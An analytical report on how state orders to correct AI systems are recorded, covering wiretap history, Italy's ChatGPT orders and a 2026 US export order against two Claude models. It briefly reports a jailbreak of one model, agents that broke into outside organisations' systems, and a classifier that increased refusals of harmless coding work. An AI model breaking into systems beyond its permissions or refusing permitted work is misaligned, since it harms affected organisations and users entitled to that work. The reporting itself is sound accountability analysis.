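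*The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, explains that Ericsson supplied the wiretapping function in two parts. One part copied the calls. The other was an optional management program in which phone company staff recorded each court-ordered wiretap. An auditor could compare those records with the wiretaps actually running, and any wiretap without a matching record would be suspicious. Vodafone's Greek network received the first part in a software upgrade in 2003, but the company had not bought the second, so the network could intercept calls but had no list of authorised wiretaps to check them against. The management program might not have caught these intruders, who were very good at hiding, but without it auditors could not make the comparison.

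Vodafone then lost much of the remaining evidence. Its chief executive had the illegal software removed a day after technicians isolated it, which probably warned the people behind it. Vodafone later wiped access logs during another upgrade and destroyed visitor books under its normal retention policy. The Greek regulator fined the company €76 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis read hundreds of pages of testimony given to a parliamentary committee and could explain the intrusion in detail, but in 2007 they still didn't know who had done it or whether anyone inside the company was involved.

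Greek police were supposed to go through the company with a warrant, so this was not a case of official direct access. It is still a warning that someone other than the state may get hold of any built-in control function, including a control interface for an AI system. To detect this, an auditor needs to compare the model log with a separate set of order records. The case also shows that the value of an independent copy depends on how carefully the company keeps it, which is one reason researchers have proposed cryptographic records of wiretaps.

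### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A wiretap copies a conversation without changing it, so the people on the line hear nothing unusual. But users can notice a state correction. The blood-thinner patient knew at once that the chatbot had declined to answer, and thousands of refusals would probably attract attention even if neither the ministry nor the company announced anything.

Outsiders can investigate such changes systematically. Human Rights Myanmar used measurements from January 2025 to January 2026 that tested whether a website would load through a particular operator and, if not, how it was blocked. It could break down the results by time, place and company. A chatbot is harder to test this way because its answers depend on how the question is worded and its developer changes it for many reasons.

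Noticing a change also doesn't reveal who ordered it. In *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands*, Samantha Ndiwalana of the research group Ranking Digital Rights reports that Qatar's main operator, Ooredoo, blocked the gaming platform Roblox in 2025 under an unpublished government directive. The block was obvious to players, but neither the regulator nor Ooredoo, which is mostly state-owned, formally justified it. Ndiwalana adds that governments have used informal channels to make operators cut their services and then falsely blamed technical faults.

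A more basic problem with the comparison is that a state correction most resembles an order to block a site, suspend a customer or shut down a network, and even states with direct access for listening have often sent such orders to the company. Russia's security services could intercept a subscriber's calls without telling the operator, but to suspend that subscriber's service, they legally had to send the operator a reasoned written order from the head of the agency. Similarly, Telenor could give no figure for interceptions in Pakistan but counted 85 shutdown requests there.

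The likely explanation is practical. Equipment that copies calls can't switch off a mast, so the state still needed the company's engineers. The history of phone networks is therefore strong evidence about what happens to records when a state no longer needs the company, but much weaker evidence about direct correction, which states seem to have used less on those networks. A control interface for an AI system would remove the need for the developer's engineers, and written orders could disappear as a result.

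### Phone companies as a check

An intermediary company is supposed to scrutinise state orders and keep a record of them, but phone companies have a poor history of doing either. In June, Ranking Digital Rights (2026) assessed 12 of the world's most powerful operators for the first time since 2022. Ndiwalana reports that all 12 disclosed something about how they handle shutdown orders, but only MTN, Telefónica and Telenor published how many they had received, and only MTN and Telefónica were clear about which authorities had issued them. None reported any censorship demands made through informal channels. Disclosure about shutdowns was worse overall than four years earlier, even though campaigners counted a record 313 shutdowns worldwide in 2025.

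Good written procedures didn't guarantee useful records. The Mexican company América Móvil ranked first for explaining how it handles government demands, but it didn't publish how many censorship requests it received. The South African operator MTN once published a transparency report that showed far more demands for user data in Iran than anywhere else, and later replaced it with a version that left out the Iranian data. MTN argues that its 49% stake in the Iranian company doesn't let it influence decisions there.

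Outside pressure on the operators has weakened too. Four of the 12 belonged to the Global Network Initiative in 2022, and by 2026 only Orange and Telenor were still active. Ranking Digital Rights found that Vodafone, which had campaigned against direct access a decade earlier, left the initiative and became less open about how it handles censorship demands.

Refusals appear to be rare. In Bangladesh, Telenor received 3,697,888 requests for historical data in 2025 and met 99.998% of them, leaving fewer than 100 unmet. Most may have been lawful, but it is hard to believe anyone examined 3.7 million requests very carefully. Telenor's policy is to refuse requests that lack a clear legal basis only as far as it can without risking disproportionate reprisals. Companies also have less reason to resist where the law protects them from lawsuits, as Congress protected US phone companies that had helped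 with warrantless surveillance.

Telenor's conduct in Myanmar is probably the most serious failure among these cases. After the 2021 coup, the company gave the military junta call logs and location data for suspected political opponents, which activists say led to arrests and executions. The handovers eventually became public, and Ndiwalana writes that Telenor, which is majority-owned by the Norwegian state, admitted them in 2026 in response to legal action. Reports later emerged that an internet provider in Myanmar had bought censorship and surveillance technology under the junta. The provider denied it, and no court remained where anyone could test the denial.

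## What record does a formal order to the developer leave?

A written order to an AI company leaves copies with both the state and the company, and several people have to write something down before the system changes. When the order names a legal power and isn't secret, it is probably the best-documented way for a state to correct an AI system. Outsiders can often get the order itself, but they have much more trouble finding out why the company accepted it and what its engineers did in response.

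### From the letter to the changed chatbot

In the blood-thinner case, the ministry's letter would set off roughly the steps below, though companies and countries differ in the details.

| Step | Document it creates | Who can usually obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Written order | Signed letter or decision that names a legal power | Ministry and company; others if the ministry publishes it or answers an information request |
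| Review by company lawyers | Memo or emails | The company |
| Narrowing or challenge | Letters between company and ministry | Both sides; others through an information request, with exemptions |
| Engineering change | Work ticket, new code or prompt, test results | The company, and a court or regulator that can compel it |
| Notice to users | Message in the chatbot or an email | The users, and anyone they show it to |
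| Publication | The order's text, or a figure in a company report | Anyone |
| Court review | Written arguments, evidence, judgment | The parties; the public can normally read the judgment |

A journalist who can't get the order and the correspondence from the company can ask the ministry, which also has both. Normally, only the company has the legal review and the engineering records.

OpenAI's published policy, in effect since 1 January, requires officials who want it to remove or restrict content to write from a government email address, identify the content and explain the legal basis (OpenAI 2026). OpenAI then weighs the legal basis, its own terms of use and the effect on users' human rights, and decides "whether and to what extent" to remove the content.

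OpenAI is stricter about requests for user data. These must name an individual officer, and the company promises to tell the user before it hands over any data, except in emergencies and similar cases or where the law forbids it. Requests to restrict content don't have to name an officer, and OpenAI only reserves the right to notify users about them. The weaker rules therefore apply to the requests that most resemble a state correction. The policy is also written for existing content, such as a shared conversation, and doesn't mention demands to change how a model answers in future.

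Company lawyers can add a lot to the file. *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice* (Ross, 2026) recounts a meeting that the Global Network Initiative convened in 2026, where companies described how they handle demands for user data. They try to read requests narrowly, ask exactly what the authority needs and why, and sometimes send it their own reading of the law. A lawyer who receives the ministry's letter might similarly ask whether the medicines act covers chatbots, whether the order applies abroad and when it ends. Each question sent to the ministry adds another dated letter to the file, but if the lawyer settles a doubt alone, the answer stays in an internal memo.

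Software companies normally keep a history of changes to their code, with the author, the reviewer and the time, but this history may not link a change to the order that prompted it. If the engineer's ticket reads "legal request, block dosage answers" and doesn't cite the ministry's letter, an investigator who has both documents must still infer that the letter led to the ticket. Copying the letter's reference number into the ticket would fix this. Retraining is harder to document because it spreads the change across the model's weights, so the company would also have to keep the training data and the test results.

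### What an order must contain under Article 9

Article 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) already sets minimum contents for one kind of order, in which a court or authority tells an online service to act against specific items of illegal content. The power to give the order comes from other laws, which differ considerably between countries. The table compares Article 9 with the seven items that a usable record needs.

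| Item | What Article 9 requires |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The authority's identity, but not the name of the official who decided |
| Legal power | A reference to the EU or national law behind the order |
| Exact content | Enough information to find the material, such as a web address |
| Reasons | Why the material is illegal, citing specific provisions |
| Time and duration | The company reports when it acted, but the order needs no end date |
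| Change made | The company reports what effect it gave to the order |
| Who may inspect | The affected user receives reasons and ways to seek redress; regulators in other EU countries receive a copy |

The Slovenian regulator AKOS's guidance, *Decisions to act against illegal content*, lists what an order must contain. The company's duty to report back, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 4 — 10)*, is perhaps the most valuable part, because it records the state's reasons and the company's action in one exchange. The authority must then send the order and the reply to a national coordinator, who forwards a copy of the order to counterparts across the EU. Those copies are still inside government, but the authority that gave the order doesn't control them. The provision on users, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also gives the affected person a statement of reasons.

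This scheme suits chatbots poorly. The ministry wants to prevent answers that the model has not yet written, so it has no web address to cite, and lawyers can dispute whether the Act covers a chatbot's own answers. The ministry would probably have to rely on another law, but it could still use Article 9 as a template and add the responsible official's name, an end date, and a description of the behaviour it wants to change.

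### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act comes much closer to a state correction. It gives the European Commission powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system off the market and recall as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. A company can disable a model on its own servers, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

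A provider that doesn't comply with such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the power to make such a request as the last of three steps. The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents and then evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary.

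The required paperwork depends on the step. A demand for documents must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*. Article 93, which covers requests for measures, has no such list, but Article 94 applies general EU product rules, under which a measure must state its exact grounds and the company normally gets a hearing first. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision. Changes that a company agrees to in a dialogue without such a decision could leave no public record.

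These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". It had not publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents before, according to Cornelißen in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

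In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic at a conference in Dublin, as Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests concerned agents that had broken into outside organisations' systems during the summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts the Euronews report, the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). By early December the AI Office appeared to have used only its power to request information, so nobody yet knows what a recall order would look like or how much of it the public would see.

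### Italy and ChatGPT

The best public example of a whole order is older, from March 2023. On 30 March, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued urgent order number 112 under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. Ten days earlier, a software fault had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) summarises the order's findings that OpenAI gave people no proper notice, had no legal basis for training on personal data, produced inaccurate information about people and didn't check users' ages. The order required OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy as soon as it received the order, and to reply within 20 days.

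The Italian authority restricted data processing, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. The documents record these as separate acts, although people often describe them as Italy banning ChatGPT, which is reasonable shorthand.

Garante Privacy issued a second order, number 114, on 11 April, after a video meeting and letters in which OpenAI asked for the restriction to end. In this order, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which is available in Italian and English, Garante Privacy offered to suspend the restriction once OpenAI had carried out the first seven of nine measures. A later decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), includes what OpenAI reported back.

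| Measure | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice about personal data in training | 30 April | Published a privacy policy that covers training |
| 2. Let people object to the use of data obtained from third parties, even if they don't use ChatGPT | 30 April | Added a form for objections and deletion |
| 3. Let people correct false data about themselves, or erase it if correction is impossible | 30 April | Still researching correction; took requests by email or form |
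| 4. Show the notice at sign-up | 30 April | Added links on the home, login and sign-up pages |
| 5. Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Switched to "legitimate interest" |
| 6. Let users object to training on their data | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Add an age gate that excludes minors, based on the age they declare | 30 April | Blocked under-13s; asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
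| 8. Submit a plan for real age checks, to start by 30 September | 31 May | Sent options in May; chose the verification firm Yoti in September |
| 9. Run a media campaign, with contents agreed with the authority | 15 May | One newspaper interview, notices in two newspapers, a web page and a planned video |

This order leaves a very good record. It names the commissioners, cites the exact power it was issued under, sets deadlines and explains how to appeal. Anyone can compare the demands with the reported changes and see, for example, that the authority asked for an age gate to exclude minors and OpenAI built one that admitted teenagers who said they had a parent's consent.

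The ninth measure caused most of the problems. On 18 May the authority objected strongly because OpenAI had run its campaign without first agreeing the contents with it. OpenAI then proposed television and radio messages, which the authority considered unlikely to reach enough people.

In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month campaign. More than a third of the fine, €5.68 million, was for not properly carrying out the campaign required by the earlier published order. Another €9 million was for breaking rules on transparency, legal basis and age checks, and €320,000 was for not notifying the authority of the March data breach.

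On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole 2024 decision, including the fine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It held that the Italian authority should have handed the case to its Irish counterpart. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the data protection authority in the country of a company's main EU base leads cross-border cases, and the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds, so it didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken data protection law or disobeyed the order about the campaign.

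Some legal scholars find the ruling unconvincing. *Establish, Then Escape?* argues that Ireland could hardly gain authority over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there, so perhaps no regulator can now punish that conduct. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* notes that the questions have passed to Ireland, at least in principle.

The order still changed the product. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits it with the privacy notice, the training opt-out and the age checks. But Bovens's definition of accountability includes possible consequences, and here a nearly complete record led to no lasting fine or other consequence. The same article mentions that the authority removed the 2024 decision from its website after the court suspended it in 2025. That decision contains a detailed account, with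 reference numbers, of the letters in which OpenAI described its changes. Readers can still find the decision because an Italian banking-law site kept a copy.

### Why a company might resist

Sending orders to a company is useful as a check only if the company sometimes pushes back. The standard argument that it will comes from research on surveillance. In *Surveillance Intermediaries*, Rozenshtein (2018) uses the title term for companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook, which hold the data that governments want. He argues that they have financial and ideological reasons to resist, and that they do so by insisting on formal procedure and going to court, designing products that make surveillance harder, and trying to win over legislators and the public. Their resistance exposes the executive to more control by courts and legislators, who might otherwise never hear of a demand.

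His opening example is Apple's fight with the FBI in 2016, when a court ordered Apple to help unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple challenged the order and argued its case in public, which turned an order about one phone into a national debate.

Procedure and publicity carry over well to AI corrections, but product design carries over less well. Apple could build a phone that it was unable to open, but a company that runs its own model can nearly always change what the model does, so it can't claim that compliance is impossible. The company may also have less incentive to resist, because customers resent a company that hands over their messages, but few would notice a filter on questions about one drug.

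An AI developer that relies on government contracts or permits might behave more like the phone companies, which seldom resisted, than like Apple in 2016.

### What transparency reports count

Google published the first transparency report on government demands in 2010, and OpenAI and Anthropic have recently begun publishing their own. But Ross observes that these reports don't currently seem to cover whether a government tried to demand changes to training data or to guardrails, the safeguards that limit what a model will do. A company could count every request for user data and still leave out the blood-thinner order, because the order asks for no data and removes no existing content.

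Campaigners want reports to specify which authority made each kind of request, under which legal power, and how the company responded. Such reports would provide at least a summary of the orders and the resulting changes. A company that has to publish figures also needs a system for tracking demands, without which it might not know how many it had received.

Very few laws require companies to report government demands. One exception is the Digital Services Act, which makes many online services publish yearly counts of the orders they receive from EU authorities. An investigator would learn much more from copies of the orders. The Lumen Database at Harvard comes closer to meeting that need, and by June 2026 it held more than 75 million notices asking companies to remove material from the web. A similar archive of orders to change AI systems would give the public copies that neither the state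 nor the developer held.

### Weaknesses of the channel, and some replies

Legal privilege can hide the company's review of the order because it generally protects confidential advice between lawyer and client. The patient's family might obtain the ministry's letter and the engineer's ticket but not the memo in which a lawyer warned that the order had no legal basis. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that privilege protects communications and not the underlying facts, so the engineer would still have to answer questions about the filter. In EU competition investigations, privilege does not cover advice from a company's own employed lawyers, though it is unclear whether the same would apply under the AI Act. The letters between the ministry and the company matter more than the memo for tracing the state's part, and they are generally not privileged because each side sent them to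 the other.

A second objection is that the reviewer works for a business. In March 2023 ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, so OpenAI had a strong reason to get back online. Seventeen days after the second order, it reported that it had met the first seven demands, but it fell short on the campaign, which would have cost money and told Italians how to have their data deleted. Self-interest may not explain the shortfall, as OpenAI blamed its small size and the short deadline. Either way, users can't count on company lawyers to defend their interests when those differ from the company's. But a self-interested lawyer still has reason to check that the ministry has the power it claims, and most of the benefit to the record comes from that check.

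Disclosure is often voluntary, and a company that wants good relations with a government may prefer to keep quiet. Securities law does require some disclosure. A company listed in the United States must report material legal proceedings, including any it knows a government authority is contemplating, and EU rules require listed companies to publish price-sensitive information promptly, with some room for delay. A listed developer would almost certainly have to disclose a recall of its main model. It wouldn't have to disclose the blood-thinner filter, because investors would hardly care about it, however much it mattered to the patient. Companies also write these disclosures for shareholders, so they may describe the effect on revenue without mentioning the official or the statute. A company without listed securities generally has no such duty.

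The most serious objection is that the channel gives a private firm a say in public decisions. *Developments in the Law (2018)*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, notes that intermediaries decide how critically to examine a request and how much to slow it down, which may or may not benefit the public. OpenAI, for example, has a policy of deciding "to what extent" it should restrict content. In an emergency, someone could be injured while the state and the firm spend a week exchanging letters about what "dosage advice" means.

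The record depends on how binding the order is. If the law lets a company ask questions and go to court but penalises it for disobeying a valid order, a judge makes the final decision. The order can also take effect before the dispute is settled. Italy's first order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the legal dispute continued for the next three years.

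## What did the June 2026 order against two Claude models put on record?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. It issued the order in a confidential letter, whereas Italy's data protection authority had published its order about ChatGPT. The press published the letter's text within four days. It is still unclear what officials told Anthropic by telephone before they sent the letter, and what evidence they had.

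### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse such as hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

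The administration and Anthropic dealt with each other mostly by telephone on the morning and early afternoon of 12 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts could be true, but neither side has published a note of the calls.

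The letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had shut both models off for everyone. American users lost access because of how Anthropic complied, much as had happened with OpenAI and ChatGPT in Italy. If the source described the 1 pm demand correctly, it was broader than the letter.

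Later documents have already confused the ultimatum with the letter. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for related records in September, and its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a sworn statement by one of the group's lawyers, likewise puts the shutdown within ninety minutes of the directive. By the timings that Anthropic and Axios gave, the ninety minutes ran out almost three hours before the letter came, and the company then took more than four hours to act on it. If the ultimatum had been in writing, a careful litigant could probably have avoided this mistake.

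### A confidential notice to one company

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter. His department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, uses these letters to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something that didn't need one before. The bureau doesn't have to propose a rule or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used the letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and that the government doesn't publish them.

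Secrecy has a reasonable purpose here, since a public notice could tell a hostile buyer which supplier to avoid, and a detailed one about Fable 5 might have taught people the jailbreak. But the procedure leaves few records elsewhere in government. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that this letter had no interagency review and didn't need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, so they would normally have their own records.

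Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes its central demand that Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it.

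Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw a copy of the letter, reported that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The two reports are compatible because such a risk is the legal test for this kind of letter, and Lutnick asserted that the models met it without giving supporting facts.

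He relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

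Until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, most lawyers outside the company and the government had to guess at the order's legal basis. Just Security's analysis described the version of the "is informed" power that deals with weapons of mass destruction. On 15 June, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the export regulations the most likely basis and noted that nobody had made the actual one public. Once the letter was published, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* could ask more precisely why Lutnick had used a provision about military intelligence in a defined set of countries to restrict every foreigner in the world.

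### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The main legal question about the order is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone in Toronto types a question into Fable 5. The person gets back an answer, but the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls.

Export law covers some transfers that never cross a border. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule would probably cover an Anthropic engineer from abroad who works directly with the model's weights. Ordinary users never see the weights, and the bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone doesn't count as a release. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau said in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. All three opinions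 were still on the bureau's website. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

The government has not argued its side in public, so its supporters have had to make the case for it. One argument is that access to a model might amount to a slow release of the technology, because of distillation, in which someone asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. The Harvard essay counters that people can also reverse-engineer source code from a finished program, with effort, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes finished programs. Rozenshtein suggests instead that the answers themselves are controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, say, tools for a cyberattack. That seems to fit the government's worry better, but Lutnick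 restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers.

Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". I think the objections are stronger than the replies, at least for ordinary users, though no court has ruled on them.

### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

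David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and still an adviser, gave its version of events on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, that Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that officials then acted "reluctantly". He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique mostly consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws found this way were minor and already known. The company also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, although it had read a report it believed was the basis for the order. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered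 export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic has more evidence on the technical question. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. One test in Amazon's report had produced code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose to show Moussouris the report. Its first statement also said that the model had identified flaws but did not mention the exploit code.

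Who refused what on the telephone is much harder to establish. President Trump said on 19 June that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and responded quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account, unless Trump meant only what the company did after the order.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5. Officials were already annoyed that the company had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms firm they suspected of links to China. A record of the order that gave proper reasons would let a reader tell whether these worries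 played a part.

Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, the same centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Perhaps an earlier evaluation reached a different conclusion, or looked at what the model could do without safeguards. The department does not seem to have published any such evaluation.

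### What Anthropic had to do to get the models back

Lutnick's first letter explained how to apply for a licence but, as far as the reporting shows, not what would end the requirement. For two weeks, the public had two quite different accounts of that condition. Sacks wrote that the administration would lift the requirement once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan summarise press accounts in which officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

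On 26 June Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported the decision and said more than 100 institutions had been approved. His letter listed them in an annex, and he kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He cited "significant progress" and a promise to work with the government on protocols and standards, but didn't elaborate. Bloomberg's reporters could not establish what steps had satisfied him (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Protect Democracy says that neither the institutions' names nor the criteria for choosing them were public by September.

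Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models and announced it on X. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In a letter that Reuters saw, he named three commitments by Anthropic. DW lists them as looking for and dealing with security risks, cooperating on protocols for these and future models, and reporting malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic published much more detail. It had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also led to more refusals of harmless coding work. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

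So a reader can find out what Anthropic did and promised, but not which parts the government required. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the terms are undisclosed and that the letter has no criteria for reimposing the controls and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm had represented a customer suing over the order, so it isn't neutral, but the omissions are real. If Lutnick declared a breach, outsiders could not check Anthropic's conduct against the terms.

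### The order against the seven items

| Item | What became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The Commerce Department, with Lutnick's signature | Company statement and press reports on 12 June; an official confirmed the sender by the next day |
| Legal power | Two provisions of export law | Press copies of the letter |
| Exact content | The letter's text | Bloomberg, 16 June |
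| Reasons | A general risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, without evidence | Press copies; rival accounts from Sacks and Anthropic |
| Time and duration | From 5:21 pm on 12 June "until further notice"; withdrawn on 30 June | Anthropic, the press and Lutnick's post |
| Change made | Both models off for everyone; later a new classifier for Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| Who may inspect | No arrangement for outsiders | |

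The record is surprisingly full for a confidential order, but it is weakest on the reasons. The issuer is also less certain than the signature suggests, because Bessent, the National Cyber Director and White House officials all took part at some stage and the letter doesn't show who made the decision.

The government published very little of the record itself, mainly Lutnick's announcement that the order was over. While the order was in force, the public depended on Anthropic and on whoever gave reporters the letter for information about it.

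### Congress and the customer's lawsuit

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for most of what the record lacked, including the technical evaluations and the names of those who prepared them, the date and channel of the first warning to Anthropic, the criteria for lifting the order, and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets for controls on emerging technology.

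The deadline was 26 June, the day of the partial clearance. If the department replied in writing, it does not seem to have published the reply. Kessler gave some answers at a hearing in July. He admitted, among other things, that there had been no interagency review, but he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. At the same hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies.

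Anthropic negotiated over the letter and did not sue. The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act.

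Legion was in a far better position to sue than Roman Zakharov had been in Russia, because it could identify the order, who issued it, its legal basis and when Legion's developers lost access. But according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion dropped the suit once access was restored. The court never decided whether remote use is an export, and the department can send the same letter again.

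### If officials had switched the models off themselves

There was no control interface through which the department could suspend a Claude model, so we can only infer what the public would have known if there had been one.

Users would still have noticed the outage, since Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The company would surely have told them that it hadn't caused the outage. They would soon have suspected the government, and an official might have confirmed its involvement, as one did in June.

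A direct channel would probably also have left a clearer record of who cut off American users. It couldn't have sorted people by nationality any better than Anthropic could, so officials would have had to choose to cut off everyone themselves. In June, they ordered a restriction on foreigners and the company turned it into a worldwide shutdown, so each side can say the other was responsible.

The public would most likely have missed the legal basis if officials had used an interface instead of writing to Anthropic. Lutnick had to write because he needed Anthropic to act, and a threat of criminal penalties has to cite some law. Officials using an interface might have cited none. Without a letter, the lawyers would still have been guessing which power the department had used, and Legion would have had to sue over an outage. An internal government document might have leaked instead, and the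 letter itself may have come from an official, since nobody has said publicly who gave it to Bloomberg. But a letter to a company gives reporters a second possible source.

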